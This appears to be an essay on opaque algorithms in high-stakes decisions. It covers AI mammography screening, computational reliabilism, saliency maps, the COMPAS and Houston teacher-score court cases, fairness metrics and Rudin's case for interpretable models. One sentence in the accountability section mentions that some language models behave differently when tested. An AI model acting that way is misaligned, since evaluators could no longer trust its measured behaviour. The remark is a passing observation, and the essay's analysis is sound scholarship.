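The trial tested radiologists working with the software, so its results already include any harm done when the software misled them. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers rated 46% of mammograms correctly, down from 82%, and inexperienced readers rated 20% correctly, down from 80%. The experimenters made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a clinic would see,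 so the drop is weak evidence about ordinary screening. Still, a radiologist who has seen the AI's score is not an independent check on it. The MASAI researchers had hoped to use this influence to make readers more alert to high scores and more relaxed about low ones.

### Computational reliabilism

Goldman's reliabilism fits this situation well, but it doesn't explain how anyone can know that a program is a reliable process. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, address this question for computer simulations. They accept that no human can check every step of a large computation, but argue that researchers can still be justified in believing its results. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, this justification comes from four sources of evidence that a program is reliable.

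The first is verification and validation. Engineers verify a program by checking that it computes what they intended, and validate it by comparing its outputs with the world. Validation is strong for Transpara. Before MASAI, researchers had run it on old mammograms with known outcomes, and it gave a score of 10 to 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Verification is weaker, because engineers can check the code that runs a neural network but have no specification of what its learned weights should be.

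The second source is robustness analysis, which means checking whether a result holds when the assumptions or details of the model change. The evidence here is mixed. O'Hare reports in *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* that a 2026 study of 175,000 women in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) found more cancers and fewer false positives with software from a different company, so the benefit doesn't seem to be limited to Transpara. But MASAI used one version of one program with one type of X-ray machine. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that a newer version, run on past examinations, gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version in the trial. That is probably an improvement, but it also changes which women get a second reader,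 and the trial did not test that change. Lång and colleagues are keeping the trial's mammograms to run later versions on them.

The third source is the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. Mammography clinics adopted an earlier kind of detection software that raised false positives and, in one study, found 34% more in situ cancers but no more invasive ones. Researchers concluded that its use could not be justified. A long record of use is not enough to justify trust. Hundreds of US hospitals used a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone tested it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers did, the program missed two-thirds of cases, and 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors had not noticed because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

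The fourth source is expert knowledge, which covers the skill of the people who build, set up and use the program. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists in MASAI had more than five years of experience in breast imaging. Their experience supports the trial's results, but it also limits how widely those results apply, because a clinic with less experienced staff might do worse.

Durán and the ethicist Karin Jongsma extended the theory to medicine in 2021, in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They argue that a reliable program gives a doctor good reason to believe its results but does not determine what the doctor should do. A biopsy may leave no doubt that a woman has a small in situ cancer, for example, but whether to operate depends partly on what she thinks of the risks.

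*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) widens the theory again and sorts the evidence into three types: the program's technical performance, its connection to established science, and the scrutiny of its results by other people. Accuracy belongs to the first type, and Durán uses a notorious face-sorting program to show that it is not enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals. Its AUC, the probability that a program ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.954 (guessing scores 0.5). Durán holds that this score gives no reason to believe that a particular man is a criminal, because no accepted theory connects crime with the shape of a face, and what counts as a crime depends on law and society. Tumours, by contrast, have a visible structure, and pathologists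 have long-established methods for recognising cancer under a microscope.

The third type of evidence is also stronger for mammograms. The MASAI researchers registered their plan in advance, and others are now testing similar methods elsewhere. In November 2026 England launched a trial called EDITH, which should take three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). EDITH will include 660,000 women (ISRCTN trial registry) and compare the usual two readers with AI used either as the second reader or to decide which mammograms need two readers.

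Durán admits that the theory lists kinds of evidence without specifying how much each one counts or how many are enough. A vendor could therefore point to a famous research team and a high score on old images and claim to have satisfied most of the list. For AI that reads mammograms, the item that matters most is the randomised comparison.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London reached a similar conclusion in 2019, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, by comparing software to drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. They have treated bipolar disorder with lithium since the mid-twentieth century, and researchers still disagree about why it works. Doctors accept such treatments because trials show that they help. London argues that demanding more of software would be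 inconsistent, and harmful if it led hospitals to choose a less accurate program because it was easier to explain.

London adds that medical explanations have often been wrong. In a well-known case, cardiologists prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors, because these heartbeats were a warning sign of sudden death. The explanation was convincing and the drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but a randomised trial found that patients on two of the drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

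The comparison has limits. A drug stays the same molecule, while companies update their software. Human bodies are also more alike than hospitals' X-ray machines and record-keeping. Durán cites Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments, which agreed with local doctors in only a fraction of cases in South Korea and Denmark. He concludes that a program may be reliable in one place and not in another. London's argument supports relying on Transpara where conditions resemble those of the trial, and testing it again where they don't.

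### Models that were right for the wrong reason

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known case against relying on accuracy alone. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that low-risk patients could stay at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including a rule that asthma *lowers* the risk of dying. A hospital that followed this rule would have sent pneumonia patients with asthma home. The pattern in the records was real, but it arose because hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them.

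The most accurate model was a neural network trained on the same records. The researchers decided not to use it. They could have corrected for asthma, but they feared the network had learned other patterns of the same kind that nobody would notice.

London's defenders can reply that the researchers tested the wrong thing. The models predicted deaths under the care that patients were already getting, but the plan was to change that care. A randomised trial of the plan would have exposed the error. Durán similarly argues that the model was statistically accurate, but that doctors expected a prediction that assumed the same care for everyone. The reply is correct, but a trial would have exposed the error through the deaths of patients with asthma, whereas someone who could read the rules found it before anyone was hurt.

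This is an advantage of inherently interpretable models, and there is little reason to prefer an opaque model when an interpretable one is about as accurate. Caruana and colleagues built an interpretable model for pneumonia, using inputs such as age and blood pressure. Building one for mammograms is much harder because the inputs are pixels. The danger is also smaller with mammograms, because a biopsy shows whether a woman has cancer regardless of the care she has had. And in MASAI, a radiologist looked at every examination, so the software never cleared a woman on its own.

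A network can also be accurate for reasons unrelated to the disease. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from American hospitals. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital system showed pneumonia, compared with only about 1% from another. A network could identify which system an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, partly from details such as the metal markers that radiographers place beside the patient. It could therefore predict pneumonia fairly well from the hospital system alone. When Zech and colleagues trained a network on images from both systems, its AUC was 0.93 on new images from those systems but 0.82 on images from a third.

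Collecting images from many places, as Transpara's developers did, doesn't rule out this kind of shortcut, and can even create it if some places have more disease than others. Testing in a new place reveals it. In MASAI, the software couldn't have gained anything by recognising the type of machine, because every woman had her X-ray on the same type, but this also means the trial didn't test how the software performs on other types. Zech and colleagues found the problem by comparing outputs across hospitals, which anyone with labelled images can do without interpreting the network.

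### Why heat maps are a poor substitute

Many developers offer a post-hoc explanation in the form of a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the network's output. If the colour falls on a metal marker instead of the lungs, the doctor has reason to be suspicious.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several ways of making heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They took a trained network and replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explained its reasoning should change completely. Some methods produced maps that did, but with others, including the popular guided backpropagation, the map barely changed and looked much like the output of a simple program that traces edges in a picture. A doctor would have seen the outline of the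 right organ and felt reassured, although the network no longer worked.

A heat map that passes this test still shows only where the network responded, not why. Two methods can also give contradictory maps for the same image, and Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation may raise doctors' trust without making them better at spotting wrong outputs. Transpara's marks look similar to a heat map, but they only point to a spot that the radiologist can examine. MASAI tested the whole procedure, including the marks. They can be useful even if they reveal nothing about the network's reasoning.

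### Who answers for the result

Inkeri Koskinen raises a different kind of objection in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2024). No scientist can check everything that a large project depends on, so scientists have to trust one another. Many philosophers think this trust goes beyond relying on someone to be right and requires a person who can be held to account, such as a statistician who has to answer for a careless analysis. A neural network cannot be held to account. Koskinen argues that if nobody can follow what the network does, nobody else can fully answer for that part of the work either, and the usual explanation of why we should believe science no longer holds.

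A computational reliabilist can reply that people are responsible for the tests. Lång and colleagues are responsible for the randomisation, follow-up and statistics, which other researchers can check. ScreenPoint Medical is responsible for supplying the version that the trial tested. Transpara also processes a trial image like any other, whereas some language models behave differently when tested. This reply answers Koskinen on the average result, but it works less well for a single examination, where the radiologist signs the decision but may have been swayed by a score she cannot explain.

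### Groups hidden in an average

Averages cause a further problem. Suppose a program gives the right answer for 900 of 1,000 patients, who belong to two groups of very different size:

| | Right answers | Patients | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 875 | 950 | 92% |
| Smaller group | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| Everyone | 900 | 1,000 | 90% |

If the answer is simply yes or no, the system does no better than a coin toss for patients in the smaller group. In this practical case of the generality problem, the overall figure of 90% is correct but useless to those patients, and a doctor who quotes it to them is misleading them.

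Overall accuracy can be even more misleading in screening, because cancer is so rare. About 8 in every 1,000 women in MASAI's AI group had a cancer that was found at screening or between screenings. A program that labeled every woman healthy would have been right 99.2% of the time and found no cancers. This is why the researchers report sensitivity and specificity separately.

Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and levels of breast density, which matters because dense tissue can hide a tumour on an X-ray. But they didn't collect data on race or ethnicity, so nobody can tell from the trial whether the software works equally well for women of different origins. They also enrolled nobody under 40.

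Small groups are hard to assess even with the right data. At the trial's rates, a group of 2,000 women would have about 16 cancers. If radiologists using AI found 11 of them instead of the expected 13, the difference could be due to chance or to a serious weakness in the software. Researchers would need data on many more women to tell, which is a good reason for a trial as large as EDITH.

An audit can solve this problem if someone keeps the necessary records, but publishing the network's weights would not. Sánchez describes how Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues audited a program that selected American patients for extra care. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were sicker than white patients. The program had learned to predict medical costs as a stand-in for illness, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. In a simulation, using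 a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program had predicted costs well, so testing its cost predictions would have shown nothing wrong.

### Why patients accept an opaque reader

Only 127 of the first 80,160 women who came for screening during MASAI opted out. Opting out takes more effort than going along, so the others did not necessarily approve. Still, there are good reasons why opacity is easier to accept in breast screening than in many other assessments of people.

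First, the woman and the clinic both want a correct reading. The clinic gains nothing from sending home a woman who has cancer. But hospitals also want to save radiologists' time, and software companies want to sell licences, so their interests don't fully match hers. An employer choosing among many applicants, by contrast, may lose very little by rejecting a good one.

It also usually becomes clear whether the software was right. A biopsy usually shows soon after a recall whether the patient has cancer, and Sweden's cancer registries record cancers that screening missed. If the software gets worse after an update, the decline will eventually be visible in these results, as long as someone keeps tracking them.

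Finally, no one starts cancer treatment because of a risk score. At the safety check, radiologists had recalled 861 women in the AI group, and 244 of them had cancer. Further tests cleared nearly all the others. A false alarm causes anxiety and sometimes leads to a needle biopsy, but the woman doesn't need to understand the network to get it corrected.

This last protection does not cover a woman whose cancer the radiologist misses, because she gets no further test. In the AI group, 92% of examinations had only one reader. Once she has been diagnosed, the statistics that justify the procedure are no help to her, but her mammogram can be re-examined. In earlier studies, radiologists who looked again at the previous image found highly suspicious signs in 20–30% of interval cancers. Another expert can therefore judge, without knowing how the software reached its score, whether the first reader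 should have seen the tumour.

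## Secret scores in sentencing and in teacher dismissals

Even Transpara's maker cannot fully explain its scores, but in two American court cases about scores given to people, the makers knew their formulas and refused to disclose them. One score estimated how likely a convicted man was to commit another crime, and the other measured how much teachers had improved their pupils' test results. Both cases were about due process, the constitutional guarantee that the state must follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's liberty or property. The convicted man lost in 2016, and a year later the teachers won a ruling that led their employer to stop using the scores to dismiss them.

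### A prison sentence in Wisconsin

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report the judge received before sentencing included scores from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks from 1 to 10: misconduct before trial, any new crime, and violent crime. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and gave him six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

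Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he could not check the accuracy of a score whose formula was secret, that a score based on other people's behaviour denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS wrongly took his sex into account. Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, wrote that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about his record, such as the number of his earlier arrests (12). He could have corrected any wrong answers and argued that other facts showed the scores to be inaccurate. The judge had also given the scores "little or no weight" and had said that the sentence would have been the same without them.

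The court did restrict the use of COMPAS. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Nor may a score be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, and judges must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Every report with COMPAS scores must also carry five written warnings:

- The maker has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
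- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet tested it on Wisconsin's population.
- Northpointe designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads these warnings learns that a score of 8 may be too high, but not by how much, so it is unclear what the judge should do differently. The court itself had trouble understanding the program. Because the formula was secret, the two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used a defendant's sex. Loomis said it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with men and women with women. The court approved the practice either way, reasoning that it made the scores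 more accurate. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had also refused a brief from Northpointe.

### Teacher dismissals in Houston

From 2011 the Houston school district rated many of its teachers partly by a "value-added" score, which compares the progress of a teacher's pupils on standardised tests with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the scores with a program called EVAAS, which divided each teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of the score's uncertainty. The district put teachers with a result below −2 in the lowest of five categories, so a teacher at −2.01 got a different rating from one at −1.99, although the difference between their results was meaningless.

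In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, but by its own figures only 20%, 24% and then 25% of them left in the three school years from 2011 to 2014. The local union and nine teachers sued. Education Week (2017) reported that the scores put some teachers at particular risk, including those whose pupils were still learning English or were already doing very well.

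The district asked the United States District Court, Southern District of Texas, to dismiss the case without a trial. In May 2017, the court refused to dismiss the claim that the procedure was unfair (*Houston Federation of Teachers vs. Houston Independent School District*, 2017). Under earlier rulings, a public school must tell a teacher why it is dismissing her in enough detail for her to show any error. Houston's teachers could not show errors in their scores because SAS refused to let them or the district see its software, and the district did not check the scores it received. The district conceded that a teacher who tried to reproduce her own score would fail. The teachers' expert witness could not reproduce the scores either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher.

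EVAAS compared teachers with one another, so correcting one teacher's data meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's score. The district told teachers that it would not rerun the analysis to fix a single error because it would have to pay for it again. A teacher who wanted to verify her score would have needed the data behind all the others.

The court relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, and an appeals court held that the controllers had a right to arrange their own tests of the samples. They could contest the results only by repeating the tests, so knowing the laboratory's general methods was not enough.

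The teachers lost their other claims, including one that the scores were so poor that using them was irrational. Their own expert had agreed that a teacher's score was correlated with her effect on pupils' test results, and the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The court thus treated the scores' reliability and teachers' ability to contest them as separate questions. Scores can be accurate enough on average to justify a policy and still be unfair to a teacher who cannot check hers for mistakes.

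The ruling did not force SAS to reveal anything. The court said that if secret algorithms are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district settled before trial, in October 2017, and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores they could not verify. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the national union, this ended such dismissals in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

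### Why the results differed

The main difference between the cases was how much the scores had counted. Loomis's judge had other grounds for the sentence, and Loomis's lawyer admitted that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. Houston's school district also argued that the score was only one factor among several, but the court did not believe it. The district had set out to remove 85% of the teachers with bad scores, so a hearing officer could hardly ignore the scores.

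The people being scored also had different information. Loomis knew how often the police had arrested him, but a Houston teacher did not have the test results of every pupil in the comparison.

These differences explain the results, but they don't fully justify the Wisconsin ruling. The evidence that COMPAS didn't affect the sentence was the judge's own statement, made after Loomis had challenged the sentence. And Loomis, like the teachers, couldn't verify that his score had been calculated correctly, which was the Texas court's test. He could check the answers that went into the formula but not how the formula used them.

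Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) report in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, noticed an error in his COMPAS form only after he had been denied parole. He knew which answer was wrong, but he could not get the decision changed because, without knowing how many points the answer was worth, he could not show that it had affected his score. Bradley's argument that Loomis could check his answers holds only if finding a wrong answer is enough to get it corrected.

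### A formula that could be published

Both scores are opaque through secrecy. Neither comes from a neural network. EVAAS is a complicated statistical model, but its equations are known to SAS. COMPAS is simpler still. According to Northpointe's documentation, as Rudin and colleagues quote it, the raw score for violent crime is a weighted sum:

score = −w1 × age − w2 × age at first arrest + w3 × history of violence + w4 × vocation and education + w5 × history of noncompliance

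The last three items are smaller scores, which COMPAS calculates from answers to a questionnaire. Each w is a weight, the number of points that the item is worth. (The numbering is added here to tell the weights apart.) The company won't publish the weights. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine learning and that it would be interpretable if it were not secret.

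Secrecy also makes it hard to establish simple facts about the program. Rudin and colleagues tested the formula with data on thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida. If the formula multiplies age by a fixed number, as its documentation indicates, the lowest scores at each age should form a straight line when plotted against age. For violent crime, the line bent at about ages 22, 35 and 48 and fell more slowly after each bend. This suggests that the documentation is misleading, but the researchers point out that only the program's makers can confirm it.

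Even the number of inputs is disputed. Rudin put it at more than 130, and argued that if clerks mistype 1% of the answers, more than half of all forms will contain an error. (For 130 answers, the figure is 1 − 0.99^130, or 73%.) In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, Northpointe, now called equivant, objected to a similar count, saying that most of the 137 questions concern a defendant's needs and do not affect the risk score. The documentation that Rudin and colleagues summarise supports the company. It lists about 28 inputs for each score, which would lower the share of forms with a relevant error to about 25%, still a lot for a document that can affect whether someone goes free.

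### Errors by race

Outsiders can audit a secret score if they can get hold of its results. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County and looked up who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts scores of 5 and above as "higher risk". These are its results for about 3,700 black and 2,450 white defendants:

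| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that COMPAS was biased. Among defendants who were not arrested again, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than black ones to have been rated lower risk.

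Northpointe cited the last row in its reply. Roughly six in ten defendants rated higher-risk were arrested again in both groups, so the rating meant about the same for each. If anything, it was slightly too lenient on black defendants. ProPublica answered that this was the view of the company's customers, mainly judges, and that things looked "very different when analyzed from the perspective of the defendants".

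The two sides were answering different questions. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how often people with such scores reoffend, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know how likely the program is to give a high score anyway. When the two races have different rates of rearrest, it is mathematically impossible for a program to treat them equally on both questions unless it makes no errors.

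### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why with one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends. The positive predictive value (PPV), which Northpointe cited, is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program rates high-risk, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it rates low-risk. ProPublica relied on these two rates.

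The equation follows from counting people. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the program rates pN × (1 − FNR) of them high-risk. For every person it correctly rates high-risk, it wrongly rates (1 − PPV)/PPV people high-risk. When PPV is 0.6, for example, it makes two such mistakes for every three correct high-risk ratings. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of people wrongly rated high-risk. Dividing that by (1 − p)N, the number of people who do not reoffend, gives the false-positive rate, and N cancels out.

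Suppose a program has a PPV of 0.6 and a false-negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but half of group A reoffends and only 40% of group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffend and are rated high-risk (65%) | 325 | 260 |
| Do not reoffend but are rated high-risk | 217 | 173 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False-positive rate | 217/500 = 43% | 173/600 = 29% |

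The program treats the two groups alike by Northpointe's measure, but a law-abiding member of group A is 50% more likely than one in group B to get a high-risk rating. Using a different cut-off for each group could equalise the error rates, but a high-risk rating would then mean different things for the two groups. If both error rates were 35% in both groups, 65% of the people rated high-risk in group A would reoffend, compared with 55% in group B, so a judge would have to know a defendant's group to interpret the rating.

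In Broward County the gap was wider than in this example, 45% against 23%, because COMPAS also missed more of the white reoffenders. The equation shows that some imbalance was unavoidable, but not that it had to be this large or take this form. Nor does it decide which measure matters more. Chouldechova points out that if a high score brings a harsher penalty, unequal false-positive rates mean that people who would not have reoffended are punished unequally. That is a strong reason for a court to care about ProPublica's measure. If a high score brings help, such as drug treatment, the same imbalance does less harm. (A further measure, equal rates of selection, is common in tests of hiring software.)

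All these figures also rely on a weak measure of reoffending, because ProPublica counted new arrests, not new crimes. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour, the 51% is higher than the share who reoffended, and some of the program's apparently correct predictions were mistakes. ProPublica also made an error in preparing its data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) finds that the error raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1% and affected the positive predictive values, but hardly changed the false-positive and false-negative rates.

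Another of ProPublica's claims has held up less well. ProPublica calculated that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar records. Rudin and colleagues object that this calculation did not treat age the way COMPAS does, and that race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so race could look important even if COMPAS ignored it. They think COMPAS depends on race weakly or not at all after accounting for age and criminal history. If the program's weights had been published, outsiders could have settled the question quickly.

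### Rudin's case for simple rules

Rudin draws a more radical conclusion from COMPAS, namely that courts do not need secret or complicated models at all. She and her colleagues wrote a program, CORELS, that searches data for the best short list of rules. From the Broward County data it produced this one:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
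- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS finds such lists by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty λ for every rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Checking every possible list would take too long, so the program uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them.

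According to Rudin, the list above has about the same error rates as COMPAS on the Broward County data. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model with only four inputs (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a review of published models, finds that logistic regression, a simple statistical method, predicts reoffending about as well as more complex methods.

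Rudin sees no reason to accept an opaque model, even with a post-hoc explanation, if an interpretable one is as accurate. If an explanation method agrees with the original model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a defendant can't tell whether theirs is. An explanation can also match the model's output but give the wrong reason for it. Because race is correlated with age and criminal record, a separate model could predict COMPAS scores fairly well from race and produce the explanation "because you are black" for a program that never used race.

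An open model also makes it easier to combine the score with other facts. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Rudin and colleagues found a man with no earlier offences who was charged with kidnapping and got the lowest possible score. A judge using the short list of rules could see at once that the charge played no part in the score.

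Rudin makes two proposals. The stricter one would forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the strict proposal so that the user of an opaque model would have to show that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. The paper acknowledges that this would rule out nearly all opaque models, since it is very hard to prove that no such alternative could be built. The milder proposal is more practical, and the comparison it requires would have been enough to embarrass the buyers of COMPAS.

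Rudin concedes that companies have little reason to develop a model that anyone can copy, and that a good interpretable model takes more skill and computing to build than an opaque one. Rudin and colleagues answer the first problem by pointing out that academics have built good models that courts can use for free. The argument that people will game a published model had some force for search engines, but it is weak here because a defendant can't change his age or past arrests the way a website owner can add links. He could lie about how hard it is to find a job, which is a reason to leave that question out.

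The evidence from the short rules has limits. They match COMPAS partly because COMPAS classified only about 65% of the Broward County defendants correctly, and every method struggles to predict whether a person will be arrested within two years. The inputs also had clear meanings, unlike the pixels of a mammogram. Publishing a rule lets people see what it does and object, but the rule can still be harsh or unfair. This one predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those who have never been in trouble. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

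Openness also does not prevent bad data. In California, someone entered too low a number in a simple, open scoring system, and a man with a long criminal record went free before his trial and killed a bystander.

### Is there a moral right to an explanation?

Rudin's argument would be much weaker if an opaque model were clearly better at predicting crime. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a reason for explanations that does not depend on accuracy. People spend much of their lives under institutions that they did not choose and cannot easily leave, where officials have power over them. To look after their own interests, they need what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. This means knowing the rules well enough to plan before a decision, and being able to spot a mistake or an injustice and hold someone to account afterwards.

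For this, Vredenburgh argues, people need to know which rules led to the decision and what is supposed to justify those rules, but not every line of code. A Houston teacher would need to know how the district turned her pupils' results into a rating, and why it thought rising test scores were a good measure of teaching. The justification matters because a perfectly calculated score can still measure the wrong thing. The Texas court held that the teachers had to be able to check the calculation, but left it to the district to decide whether the measure was sensible.

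Critics doubt that a right to an explanation can be satisfied or that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Elanor Taylor argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that the kind of explanation people have moral reasons to want may be impossible to get from an automated system, and recommends judging these systems by their outcomes instead. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg go further in *No Right to an Explanation* and deny that people have such a right in most cases.

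Taylor's objection is serious for large neural networks, where nobody has the explanation to give. It hardly touches COMPAS, because Northpointe could state the weights tomorrow. Judging a system by its outcomes is also less of an alternative than it seems. ProPublica's audit did exactly that, and it told the public something important about thousands of defendants, but it would not have helped Rodríguez to show that one wrong answer had cost him his parole. On the other hand, an explanation would not have been enough for him either, unless the parole board was also willing to reconsider. The argument for a right to explanation is strongest where a person can use the explanation to get a decision changed. (In the European Union, some people subject to automated decisions now have a legal right to one.)

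### The double-standard objection

Human judges are opaque too, since nobody can inspect a judge's brain and the reasons a judge gives may not be the real ones. John Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that many critics therefore hold software to a higher standard than people. We accept a person's reasons for a decision without asking what their neurons were doing, and the authors think a similar level of explanation should be enough for a machine.

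Writing for Wisconsin's Supreme Court, Bradley raised a related worry that officials often decided about treatment and supervision by intuition or habit. She wrote that judges should be wary of conclusions about human nature that merely seem right at the time. Scores can improve on such judgments. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) reports that risk assessments have reduced costs, racial disparity and imprisonment in some places. A court that rejects a score because it is opaque may fall back on a worse human guess.

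It is uncertain how much worse judges are than algorithms at predicting rearrest. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* recounts an experiment in which Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave short descriptions of Broward County defendants to 400 people recruited online. The participants predicted rearrest correctly 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. The later study repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but found that algorithms beat people on three other sets of data. Neither experiment shows how well a judge would do, because the participants were not judges, who see much more of a case. Even if a score is better than a judge's guess, courts could use a published score instead of a secret one.

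The objection is right that nobody should demand an account of every step inside a machine when a person would only have to give reasons. But in Loomis's case the double standard favored the software. Under Wisconsin law, a sentence can be reversed if the judge imposes it without "an explained judicial reasoning process". A judge who added up points for Loomis's age and record but refused to say how many would have broken this rule. Northpointe was allowed to withhold how it weighted such factors because it was protecting a trade secret.

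There is also reason to ask more of a formula than of an unreasonable judge, because a mistake in a formula affects everyone it scores across a whole state, not just the people in one courtroom. A defendant may get a different decision from another judge but wouldn't escape a mistake in the formula that way. Publishing the formula is a small burden compared with the damage such a mistake could do.

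### Secret scores since the two rulings

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, and the Wisconsin decision remains the best-known American ruling on risk scores in sentencing. *Algorithmic fairness* finds that judges and parole boards have relied on these scores more over the last decade when deciding sentences and early release. This reliance is hard to reconcile with the opinion of Wisconsin's chief justice, Patience Roggensack, who agreed with the result in Loomis and wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

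In April 2025, the White House budget office issued new rules on AI for federal agencies and gave them a year to comply. The rules apply when an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights. The agency must test the system beforehand, monitor it and, where appropriate, give the people affected a human review and a chance to appeal. It does not have to tell them how the system weighed their data, so a person in Rodríguez's position could get a hearing and still be unable to prove that an error mattered. The rules do not bind state courts or school districts, and an agency can avoid them by treating a score as one factor among many, which is how Houston defended its teacher scores.

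Some governments have shown that secrecy is unnecessary. The federal prison system uses a score called PATTERN to help decide which prisoners can earn earlier release, and the Justice Department publishes the points for each item so that prisoners can add up their own. Even so, the department's reviews have found that PATTERN overestimates the risk for some racial groups. Since 2019, Idaho has required that the tools its courts use to assess risk before trial be open to public inspection. Defendants can see all the calculations behind their scores, and companies cannot withhold them as trade secrets.

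## Credit scores in Austria and Germany: from secret formula to published points

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit ratings, had rated her credit as too poor. When she asked how it had arrived at the rating, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score, which indicated that her credit was very good.

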